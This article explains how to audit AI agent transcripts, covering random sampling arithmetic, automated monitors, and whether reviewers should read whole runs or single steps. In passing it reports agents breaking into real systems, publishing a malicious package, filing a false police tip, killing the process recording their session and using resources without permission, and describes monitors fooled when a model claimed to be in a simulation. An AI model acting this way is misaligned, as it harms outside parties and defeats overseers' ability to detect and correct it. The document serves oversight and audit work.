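# Dividing limited review between whole AI agent transcripts and individual steps

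## Transcripts, steps and limited review time

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running code, filling in web forms and sending messages. It reads the result of each action before picking the next. Each run leaves a log, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls a "transcript". The transcript includes the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls (the commands through which it acts) and whatever the tools return. Many papers use the term "trajectory" instead. A step is one action together with its result. Overseers read transcripts to learn whether agents followed their rules, but agents produce far more transcripts than people can read.

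The Institute's own case study covered 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity exercises. Most of the transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and many passed 10,000 words. Staff read a selection by hand and used searches and automated scans for wider checks. The reading revealed that one of the nine models had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, which nobody could have learned from its success rate.

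Transcript length varies with the kind of work. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a paper on checking finished transcripts against written policies, used one collection with a median length of 27,800 tokens (a token is a little less than a word) and another with a median of 3,600. The number of transcripts can also be very large. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. Reading each of those once, at half an hour apiece, would occupy about 120,000 people for a working year. Half an hour is optimistic for some of them, since the runs that caused the harm lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that such volume threatens human oversight long before AI output becomes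 too difficult for experts to understand.

### One transcript, two ways of reading it

In this invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle complaints and has a rule that any refund above $100 needs a manager's approval. The table shows a complete run and what each of two reviewers would read of it.

| Part of the record | What happened | Whole-transcript reviewer | Step reviewer who draws step 6 |
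|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Her lamp arrived broken. Refund her and let her know." | reads | reads, to get oriented |
| Step 1 | Looks up the order: one lamp, $140 | reads | |
| Step 2 | Opens the customer's photo: cracked base | reads | |
| Step 3 | Opens the refund policy: approval needed above $100 | reads | |
| Step 4 | Refunds $70: accepted | reads | |
| Step 5 | Checks the order: $70 still unrefunded | reads | |
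| Step 6 | Refunds $70: accepted | reads | reads |
| Step 7 | Emails the customer: full refund on its way | reads | |
| Final reply | "Refund complete." | reads | |

The whole-transcript reviewer sees two payments that add up to $140 and no manager involved. The step reviewer sees one $70 refund, which is under the limit, and passes it. The transcript is bad even though none of its steps are. A step is bad if it breaks the rules by itself, while a transcript is bad if it breaks them anywhere, including through a combination of steps that are each acceptable. If the agent had refunded the $140 in one payment, a step reviewer who drew that payment would have caught it in a fraction of the time a full read takes. A step reviewer who drew step 2 would have learned nothing in either case.

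### What 250 hours buys

Suppose the shop grows until its agents produce 10,000 transcripts a week, each 50 steps long, and it can pay for 250 hours of review a week, roughly six people working full time. A whole read takes 30 minutes. A step check takes 2 minutes for the reviewer to get oriented, such as by learning the request and which rules apply, plus 1 minute for each step checked. These round figures are invented.

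Reading every transcript from the week would take 5,000 hours, or 125 full-time readers. The 250 hours available are 5% of that, enough to read 500 transcripts in full. In the same time, reviewers could check 5,000 single steps, each from a different transcript, at 3 minutes a step. Those checks would cover only 1% of the week's 500,000 steps, but they would sample half of all the transcripts, ten times as many as whole reading reaches. Whole reading takes much less time per step, 36 seconds, because the reviewer has to get oriented only once per transcript. Which method is the better use of the time depends on where the bad behaviour is, which nobody knows before the review.

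### Monitors and reviewers

Most overseers use an automated monitor to check an agent's work before people review it. A monitor is usually another language model, and it scores or flags transcripts or steps. A reviewer makes the final judgement, and can be a person or a stronger, more expensive model whose verdict the audit treats as correct. Two rates measure how well a monitor or reviewer performs. The catch rate is the share of bad items it recognises as bad when it examines them. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items it flags.

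Even a small false-alarm rate creates a lot of review work when most transcripts are acceptable. Suppose 100 of the week's 10,000 transcripts are bad, and the shop has a monitor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor flags 80 of the bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so about one in seven flagged transcripts is bad. Reading all 575 would take 287 hours, which is more time than the shop has for review. The monitor also misses 20 bad transcripts, which are among the 9,425 it didn't flag.

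Catch rates depend heavily on what the monitor reads. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the break-ins it had discovered, those that worked from the models' written reasoning would have missed the case that worried the company most, because the model kept writing that it was inside a simulation and the monitors accepted this. Human reviewers miss things too. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, warns that an auditor may examine every item and still fail to recognise a misstatement in the documents. The simplest audit arithmetic assumes a reviewer who is never wrong, so its answers can fairly be treated as a best case.

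### Before the action, or after the run

A monitor can also intervene while an agent is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors test runs live for attempts to escape the test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Before the incidents, the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

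The weakness of reading afterwards is plain enough: the thing has happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts how one model published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. No weekly review could have helped them. The company's search of 141,006 runs began on July 23 and turned up that incident and two others within a day, but the earliest dated back to April. In a milder case, which Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, a Claude model filled in a Philadelphia police form on July 18, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police heard of it from Anthropic in October. (Their records had it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it.)

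Live checks must run quickly on an incomplete record, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. In the lamp case, a live check has nothing to flag at step 4, and at step 6 it can flag a problem only if it still has access to step 4. A reviewer who reads the transcript afterwards has the full record and no agent waiting for an answer. Human review time mostly goes to this later reading, which is also where sampling is used.

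### Why a random sample supports claims about unread transcripts

In a simple random sample, a chance device such as a random-number generator picks the items, and every item has the same chance of selection. Other designs can use unequal chances, but the auditor has to know them, and none may be zero if the conclusion is to cover every item. When a reader scrolls down the list and opens whatever catches the eye, accountants call it haphazard sampling. The FRC, the British audit regulator, classes this as non-statistical in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*.

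If the shop draws 500 of the 10,000 transcripts at random and the reviewer finds nothing wrong in them, that is strong evidence about the 9,500 nobody read, because every transcript had the same chance of being drawn. Suppose again that 100 of the 10,000 are bad. Each bad transcript has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.95^100, or 0.6%. A clean sample therefore means that either the draw was very unlucky or the week had fewer than 100 bad transcripts.

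Finding no bad transcripts in the draw is evidence of a low rate, but it can't show that the rate is zero. If the week had only five bad transcripts, the draw would miss all five about 77% of the time.

The chance of catching a bad transcript depends mostly on the number reviewed, here 500, though people often worry that 5% is too small a share. If the shop had produced ten million transcripts with the same 1% bad, a random 500 would include no bad ones about 0.7% of the time, hardly different from before. Bodkin and colleagues give a table based on this arithmetic for their proposal, in which auditors question researchers about AI-written work. If a quarter of the items would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure; if 5% would fail, it takes 90. Extending the calculation to 1% gives 459 audits, just within the shop's budget of 500.

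None of this works for a set that someone picked for a reason. Suppose the shop's reviewers spend their 250 hours on 500 of the 575 flagged transcripts and find about 70 bad ones, or 14%. Applied to the whole week, that rate would mean 1,400 bad transcripts, when there are 100. Reviewers can also underestimate the rate, since a batch of flags that all prove harmless is very little evidence about the transcripts that weren't flagged. Collections of striking cases have the same defect. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, states that its cheating cases from METR's own evaluations are the ones, out of more than 100, that staff found most interesting in a quick, ad-hoc review. These cases show what agents can do, but they shouldn't be used to estimate a rate.

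### Finding and assuring

Review time can serve two competing purposes. One is to find bad items so that somebody can fix them, for example by reversing a refund, warning the police or retraining the model. The other is to give assurance about the items that nobody read.

A random sample is a poor way to find bad transcripts. In the shop's week, reading 500 random transcripts turns up five bad ones on average, while spending the same hours on flagged transcripts turns up about 70. A random sample is better for assurance, because it lets the shop bound the rate of bad transcripts across the whole week. Reading flagged transcripts leaves the shop as uncertain about the other 9,425 as it is about the monitor's catch rate, which it cannot learn by reading flags.

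*Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes checks for both wrong labels and missed ones. A Kimi language model had labelled passages in agent transcripts that were too long for people to review exhaustively. Human checkers reviewed 260 of the marked passages and agreed with 255. This is good evidence that the marks were right, but it doesn't show what Kimi missed, so a different model rechecked 1,245 transcripts that Kimi had cleared, and humans settled each disagreement. The second check can still miss passages that neither model can detect.

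Anthropic's first search for break-ins used an AI agent to cover about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. One of those held a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first-stage scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer look. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This result is impressive, but it is reassuring only if the first-stage scan missed nothing important in the other 472 million. That is fairly plausible for break-ins over the internet, which tend to leave addresses in the log, but much less so for misbehaviour that leaves no such trace. A random sample of the unflagged transcripts could be used to estimate how much the scan missed, though the sample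 would have to be enormous for events as rare as four in 481 million.

In practice, most schemes need both targeted and random review. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors use much of their budget to follow warning signs, but want some audits chosen at random so that trends are meaningful. Looking back on its case study, the UK AI Security Institute says it lacked a sampling procedure that would put a statistical bound on how common a given problem was.

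Procedures for judging a large set by checking a sample are older than AI agents. Factories began sampling their output by formal rules in the 1920s. The practice spread during the Second World War, when inspectors had to judge whole lots of munitions by testing a few, because testing a shell destroys it. Survey statisticians worked out how to sample items that come in clusters, as people do in households and steps do in transcripts. The most recent model is the risk-limiting audit, in which election officials examine randomly drawn paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and count every ballot by hand if it never is.

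## What whole-transcript review and step review each miss

Some faults in a transcript are visible in a single step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of 2,518 long agent runs, the agent killed the process recording its own session. A reviewer who drew that step and knew the request could identify the fault without reading anything else. Someone who checked only the result would have missed it, because the run counted as solved.

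Other faults are visible only to someone who reads several steps together. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Office agents routinely read files and send emails, so a reviewer could pass each of these steps alone, but together they leak the data. The same is true of the split lamp refund. Reviewers of single steps also miss omissions. If an agent pays a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible, the fault is a missing step, which no random draw can select. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, catch such omissions in coding agents with rules that apply to the whole sequence, such as one against submitting a patch that the agent never validated.

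Some faults appear only in the final reply. For example, an agent handles a refund correctly but tells the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when the record contains no subscription. A reviewer needs to read the reply to notice the claim and the steps to confirm that it is false. A step sample drawn only from tool calls never includes the reply, but an auditor can fix this by including replies among the items to sample.

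| Fault | Reply-only check | One step, with the request and the rules | Whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the process recording the session | no, unless the reply mentions it | yes, if the draw includes that step | yes |
| Reads a confidential file, later emails its contents outside | no, unless the reply mentions it | no | yes |
| Refunds without the eligibility check | no | no | yes |
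| Reports an action it never took | can raise suspicion, cannot confirm | no | yes |

The last column means only that the evidence is in front of the reviewer. The reviewer may still miss it, and the experiments below are not very encouraging on this point. No column covers faults that depend on information outside the transcript. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that break a company's policy because of facts the agent never saw. If the shop bars refunds to customers on a fraud list, and the agent never opened the list, a reviewer needs the list as well as the transcript to spot a prohibited refund.

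### The trajectory-judge experiment

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what a monitor misses when it sees only the reply. The study simulated a refund desk with seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, then reply. A fixed script followed the procedure perfectly and produced 100 clean transcripts. A second program created each faulty transcript by making one edit to a clean run and replaying it, so that the tool results stayed genuine. It produced 300 faulty transcripts, 50 for each of six types of fault, and Mohammadi knew exactly what was wrong with each one without human annotators.

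Four of the six fault types left the final reply identical to the clean run's. In these, the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy, asked for the policy on a product code it had invented, refunded without the eligibility check, or refunded an amount the check had not authorised. The other two types changed the reply, because the agent either stopped early and sent a holding message or did everything else right but added an invented promise.

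In the main comparison, the same model (Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters) served as two monitors. One received the request and the reply, and was instructed to flag a case only if the reply itself contained a reason to. The other received the full transcript and was instructed to check each step against the procedure.

The reply-only monitor could not detect the four fault types that left the reply unchanged, because for each of these faults it received exactly the same text as for the clean original. Its catch rate on them, which machine-learning papers call recall, still ran from 34% to 76% because it flagged certain kinds of reply whether or not anything was wrong. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the 50 clean cases in which the agent had rightly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Two of the fault types can occur only where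 a refund is due, and their catch rates were 74% and 76%. The other two occurred in every kind of case, and both had a catch rate of 34%. The catch rates therefore depended on which cases the program had planted the faults in. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the monitor still could not detect these faults, but its catch rates fell to between 20% and 26%.

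Paired discrimination exposes this. It is the monitor's flag rate on the faulty transcripts minus its flag rate on the clean originals from which they were made:

Δ = (pairs where it flags only the faulty transcript − pairs where it flags only the clean original) ÷ all pairs

A perfect monitor has a Δ of 1. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, as does one that flips a coin, on average. For the runs that stopped early, the reply-only monitor flagged all 50 but also flagged 17 of their clean originals, so its Δ is (50 − 17)/50, or 0.66.

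| Transcripts | Reply-only monitor: flagged | Δ | Step-checking monitor: flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, reply unchanged (200) | 109 | 0 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Stopped early (50) | 50 | 0.66 | 48 | 0.96 |
| Invented promise (50) | 25 | 0.16 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Clean (100) | 33 | | 0 | |

The step-checking monitor has a perfect record on the first row, and it raised no false alarms where the reply-only monitor raised 33. Still, zero false alarms in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of a real desk's cases were faulty, only 55% of the flags from a monitor with that rate would be correct, compared with 9% for the reply-only monitor.

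The monitor's weakness was invented promises. It caught only 9 of 50, even with the evidence in view, and its success depended mostly on the wording. It flagged a made-up voucher all eight times, but the other three invented sentences only once in 42 cases. In one case with the imaginary subscription, the monitor went through all six steps in its written reasoning, approved them, and gave a verdict of clean with a stated confidence of 0.92. A separate check of the reply against the record seems the obvious remedy, but Mohammadi did not test one.

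A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, got the same step-checking instructions and flagged 397 of the 400 transcripts, including every clean one. Its catch rate was 99%, but its paired discrimination was roughly zero. Anyone ranking the monitors by catch rate would have chosen it. A similar problem appears outside refund desks. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on matched pairs of bad and benign answers and found that models that missed less generally raised more false alarms. Their material was mostly single responses and reasoning, without agent actions.

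The score of zero applies to any monitor that sees only the request and the reply, because such a monitor can give different verdicts on identical input only by chance. The perfect score probably doesn't generalize far, because it comes from one simulated desk, six-step procedures, single planted faults and a small model running locally. The result on promises is based on four sentences.

Mohammadi also let the 14-billion-parameter model run the desk itself for 60 cases. A rule-based checker found 13 faulty, all of them early stops. The reply-only monitor flagged 11 of those and the step-checking monitor only 6, because in the other seven the agent had looked up the order and then sent an answer that read like a resolution. On the 47 cases that the checker passed, the reply-only monitor raised 18 flags and the step-checking monitor 4. Subtracting the flag rates gives 46 points for the first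 and 38 for the second, which is no real difference with 13 faults. (The checker can't recognise two of the six fault types, so a few of those flags may have been right.)

### Reply, whole record, every step

It would be easy to cite this experiment as a win for step review over whole-transcript review, but both of those were inside the winning monitor. What Mohammadi calls the step judge is a single call to a model that reads the entire transcript and has orders to examine each step. People use similar names for three quite different checks:

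- A reply-only check reads the request and the final reply.
- One pass over the full transcript reads everything and gives an overall verdict.
- A check of every step in context also reads everything, but has to reach a view on each step in turn.

The shop's own step check, which covers one step out of 50, is different again.

Mohammadi separated the effect of what the monitor saw from the effect of what it was told to do. On faults that left the reply unchanged, a monitor that saw the full transcript scored a paired discrimination of 0.69 when told to judge only the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step. The gap came entirely from the less glaring faults. When told to judge only the reply, the monitor still caught all 100 refunds that lacked the eligibility check or had the wrong amount, but it caught only 32 of 50 invented product codes and 6 of 50 redundant lookups. Telling it to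 check each step did not help when it saw only the reply. The monitor therefore needs the transcript to catch these faults, and asking it to judge every step helps it catch small breaches of procedure. A checklist would probably help human reviewers in the same way, but the study did not test this.

Dhodapkar and Pishori provide better evidence on judging steps in isolation. They tested monitors on 72 transcripts, 38 of which ended in a violation such as a data leak. A Claude Haiku model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 20 of the 38 and flagged 13 of the 34 safe transcripts. When the model also saw the three most recent actions, it caught 22 and flagged 16 safe ones, so the extra context mainly increased the number of flags. A third monitor kept a running summary of the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions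 could be undone. It caught 36 violations and flagged 4 safe transcripts.

The third result is biased in the monitor's favor, because the labels came largely from the same kind of rules that drove the monitor. Those rules also can't detect whether an agent removed the personal details from an email before sending it, so some of the Haiku model's "misses" may have been correct. The direction of the result is still believable, and it suggests a practical way to improve step review. If the reviewer who draws step 6 of the lamp transcript also gets an orientation sheet with the line "refunded so far on this order: $70", the fault becomes visible in that step. This works only for combinations that somebody thought to add up in advance.

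### Finding the faulty step in a long record

A step review that finds a fault also shows where it is, which an engineer needs to know to repair the agent. Researchers call identifying the step where a failed transcript went wrong "failure attribution", and models are still poor at it.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent commercial models on short records and somewhat longer ones. Rahman and colleagues had people label the first mistake in long software and computer-use runs and then asked six leading models to find it. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used 1,140 failed runs, which were longer than those in the other two studies.

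| Source | Average length | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, short records | 9 steps | 43% to 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, longer records | 29 steps | 25% to 39% |
| Rahman and colleagues, software | 28 steps | 26.8% (best model) |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | 33 steps | 32.3% (best model) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 156 steps | 7.6% in one pass, 24.1% with the best method |

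The tasks and models differ from row to row, so the differences in scores can't be attributed to length alone (the section on reviewer mistakes covers how judging errors grow with length). Zheng and colleagues' set of longer records is also so small that one more correct answer changes a score by 3.6 points.

Reading a transcript step by step is not reliably better than reading it in a single pass. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with three models on five sets of transcripts, and step-by-step reading did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. On the much longer transcripts of Zhang and colleagues, the single pass did better in all five sources, at 7.6% against 5.3% overall. Part of the difficulty is what Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination. In one example, a browsing agent clicks the wrong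 link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The click looks harmless but the failed attempts to recover look terrible, so a monitor that scores each step separately picks a step that is too late.

Rahman and colleagues measured how strongly mistakes cluster. In software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. This clustering makes it easier for a reviewer who samples steps to detect that something went wrong, because there are more bad steps to hit, but harder to find where the trouble began. Checking the last step is little help either, because it looked correct by itself in 84% of failed software and computer-use runs. In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

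People also struggle to locate the step where a failure began. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Agreement varies by task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 91% on customer-service tasks and 67% on software tasks, but these figures overstate agreement because they exclude transcripts on which no two of the three annotators agreed. Judging whether a run succeeded is much easier. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators gave the same answer on 89% to 99% of computer-use runs, depending on the agent. An audit that needs only a verdict on each transcript is therefore more reliable than one that needs the exact origin of each failure.

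The best-looking result comes from web agents. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to find the "key step" of each failed run, meaning the first critical error that the agent never corrected. They had a Gemini model list the candidate errors, note which ones the agent later repaired, and pick the earliest one that remained. On 150 runs, 80% of its picks were within one step of the human label. This is an easier test than an exact match, and the model was told that each run had failed and was given a guide based on people's earlier reading. The labels are also useful for more than repair, because they count steps before the key step as on track, so good early work isn't blamed for a bad ending. Step reviewers should follow the same rule so that they don't treat every step of a failed transcript as an error.

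Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, question whether such labels identify causes. They rebuilt the exact state of a coding agent's workspace at many points in 47 failed runs, let the agent continue from each point repeatedly, and counted how often it succeeded. If a step lost the task, the success rate should drop there. The team closely tested 95 steps that leading models had marked as the first mistake, and at 64 of them the rate did not drop. The models named the step with the largest drop in only 7 of 188 answers. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, though some of those flags may be fair, since an agent can make a mistake and recover. A human annotator did better on the successful runs, flagging one in ten, but the success rate also did not drop at half of the annotator's marked steps that the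 team tested.

These results are a serious problem for debugging. They matter less for an audit against written rules, because a step can break a rule without making the task less likely to succeed. Skipping a manager's approval for a refund, for example, might even make success more likely. Rule-breaking is also easier to locate when the rule is explicit and the record is short. On the five fault types where the error was a step the agent took, the step-checking monitor in Mohammadi named the right step in all 209 of its detections. We shouldn't expect the same accuracy on a 156-step record with vague rules.

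### Is step review better because it is finer?

The preference for checking steps comes from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared feedback on each line of a model's working with feedback on the final answer, and Lightman's team found that line-by-line feedback trained better checkers. The argument for doing the same with agents is that every bad transcript must contain a bad step, so a reviewer who checks steps can find everything a whole-transcript reader would find, and also learns where the problem is.

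The premise that any failure will show up in some individual step more or less holds for a worked sum, where a wrong answer means that some line doesn't follow from the ones before it. It can be false for an agent's transcript. A shop that checked every step of the week in isolation would still pass the lamp refund, so sampling more steps wouldn't catch this kind of error.

The importance of cumulative violations depends on the work. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's simulated tasks, every research-and-communication run and 80% of data-handling runs ended in a cumulative violation, compared with 3% or 4% of runs in debugging and system administration. The tasks were designed to offer temptations, but the contrast makes sense because an agent that reads customer records and sends email has many more ways to do harm through innocent-looking steps than one that repairs failing tests.

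Whole-transcript review isn't necessarily better just because it includes every step, though some evidence supports it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 210 tasks with hidden permission rules and found that agents could return a correct, harmless answer after opening resources they had no right to, and that violations accumulated as runs grew longer. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible, and a simple keyword search missed 77% of them. Catching these problems requires someone to read the record, but the monitor that approved the imaginary subscription had read the record and still approved it. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that six models vetting planned actions told good from bad best when they saw one or two at a time. Longer batches mostly made them reject more of everything,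 largely because the results of earlier actions were not yet available. A finished transcript contains those results, so this is only weak evidence against reading whole transcripts.

The shop can choose between whole-transcript review and step review for each rule. A step reviewer can enforce "no single payment above $100 without approval". To enforce "No more than $100 per order without approval", a reviewer needs to read the whole transcript or have a running total on the orientation sheet. To enforce "Promise nothing that the record does not support", a reviewer needs to check each sentence of the reply against the steps.

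## Choosing what the audit must guarantee

Before anyone draws a transcript, the shop should write down the guarantee it hopes to give after the audit. For example, it might write, "If 1% or more of this week's 10,000 complaint transcripts broke a written rule, our audit had at most a 5% chance of passing the week." This specifies the population (this week's complaint transcripts), what counts as bad (breaking a written rule), the unit (a transcript), the tolerance (1%) and the risk limit (5%). Changing the unit alone can raise the number of reviews from 299 to almost 15,000. The shop has to make these choices first because someone who has already read the sample can usually find a definition of "bad" that lets the sample pass.

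### Which transcripts, and what counts as bad

A random sample supports conclusions only about the list it came from, so reviewers need to check the list before the transcripts. Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended*, advises election auditors to draw their sample from the record of where officials stored the paper ballots. The scanner's electronic records would be more convenient, but the audit exists to check the scanner, and a malicious scanner could leave ballots off its list. The PCAOB applies the same logic to financial accounts. An auditor can't find unrecorded sales by sampling recorded ones, so the auditor starts from shipping documents instead. The shop could start from its payment provider's list of refunds and confirm that each one has a transcript. Errors in the list are easy to make. Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search for break-ins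 only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

The guarantee should also state what the audit left out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT. They excluded enterprise accounts and conversations with file attachments, among others, and warn that their rates best represent the traffic that remained. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, so a rate from that monitoring wouldn't cover the rest. The guarantee should also state the period it covers, because a week with no problems found is weak evidence about the next week if the agent's model changes in between. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of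 AI companies, want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want the findings to lapse automatically when an assumption stops holding.

The audit has to count either broken rules or harm, and each can occur without the other. The PCAOB notes that a payment with no sign of approval may still have been properly authorised. Conversely, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, points out that a system can do harm while working exactly as intended. The shop counts broken rules because they are usually easier to judge from a transcript.

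The shop also needs a policy for sampled transcripts it can't read, perhaps because the log is corrupt. PCAOB lets an auditor leave a missing item unexamined only if treating it as wrong wouldn't change the conclusion. In an audit that passes only when every review is clean, treating an item as wrong always changes the conclusion. The shop should therefore count an unreadable transcript as bad unless it can establish what happened by other means.

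### Saying what the rate is a rate of

A published figure can be nearly useless if it is vague about the unit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't work out the share of bad responses from the published numbers. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, anywhere from 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been bad.

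Kaur also warns against overcounting trials. An expert who tries a hundred attacks on a model, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. The same caution applies to agent steps, because the shop learns much less about the week from 50 steps in one transcript than from one step in each of 50 transcripts.

### How many clean reviews it takes

Suppose that exactly 1% of the transcripts are bad. A random draw then has a 99% chance of being acceptable, and n draws are all acceptable with probability 0.99^n. The shop wants that probability to be no higher than its risk limit:

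(1 − tolerance)^n ≤ risk limit

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides and dividing gives the smallest sample that will do:

n = ln(risk limit) ÷ ln(1 − tolerance), rounded up

With a tolerance of 1% and a risk limit of 5%, the required sample size is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the shop needs 299 clean reviews. If more than 1% of the transcripts are bad, a clean sample is even less likely, so 299 reviews are enough in that case too.

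| Tolerance | Risk limit 10% | Risk limit 5% | Risk limit 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Tightening the risk limit from 5% to 1% increases the work by only about half, while dividing the tolerance by ten multiplies the work by ten. At half an hour each, 299 whole reads take 150 hours, well within the shop's weekly budget of 250. Lowering the tolerance to 0.1% would take almost 1,500 hours, or six weeks of that budget.

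*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that the formula (1 − U)^n = risk limit can also be solved for U, the highest rate still compatible with a clean sample. For 500 clean reads and a 5% risk limit, U is 0.6%. At that risk limit, U is approximately 3 ÷ n.

Engineers have long used this design, which they call zero-failure testing, to demonstrate that equipment is reliable. A simple version assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains. Random drawing satisfies this assumption even though some agent tasks are riskier than others, such as a disputed refund compared with a change of address. Each draw from the whole list has a probability of hitting a bad transcript equal to the share of transcripts that are bad. The formula also assumes that each transcript is returned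 to the list before the next draw. Reviewers don't reread transcripts, so the formula slightly overstates the chance of drawing a clean sample from a bad week. This error is on the safe side, as *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts in large document collections, notes. For 10,000 transcripts, the exact required sample size is 294.

To keep the chance of any false pass at 5% across two claims, the shop needs a smaller risk limit for each. Splitting the 5% equally gives each claim a limit of 2.5%, which raises the number of transcripts required at a 1% tolerance from 299 to 368. The same 368 transcripts can serve both claims if the reviewer checks for both things.

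The tolerance is easier to choose as a number of cases. With a tolerance of 1%, the shop can rightly pass a week that contains up to 99 bad transcripts. If 99 split refunds a week would be unacceptable, 1% is too high. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less when an auditor checks how often staff deviate from a company's safeguards and has no other tests to rely on, and 10% or more when there are other tests. Those rates look high compared with the ones people want for AI agents, but a missed approval often causes no error in the accounts.

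PCAOB also has auditors consider the rate they expect to find, which matters a good deal for an all-clean audit. If 0.3% of the shop's transcripts are bad, the week is well within tolerance, yet 299 reads will turn up no bad transcripts only about 40% of the time. The shop can plan for a larger sample that allows a few bad transcripts, or it can extend the sample after finding one, under a rule fixed in advance, which the next section covers.

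### Converting between transcripts and steps

The number 299 applies to whatever the shop draws, and it is tempting to assume that 299 step checks are as good as 299 whole reads. They usually aren't. Suppose a share p of the N transcripts is bad, and each bad one has k bad steps out of m. There are then pNk bad steps among Nm steps in total, so

step rate = pk ÷ m

If bad transcripts have different numbers of bad steps, k is their average. For the shop, m is 50, and ruling out a transcript rate of 1% by checking random steps takes the following:

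| Bad steps in each bad transcript (k) | Step rate to rule out | Clean step checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 14,978 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1,497 |
| 50 | 1% | 299 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

The bottom row shows the split lamp refund. The top row shows a single unauthorised payment in an otherwise proper run, which needs fifty times as many checks as a run that is bad from beginning to end. An auditor who doesn't know k should use 1 unless there is good evidence for a higher figure.

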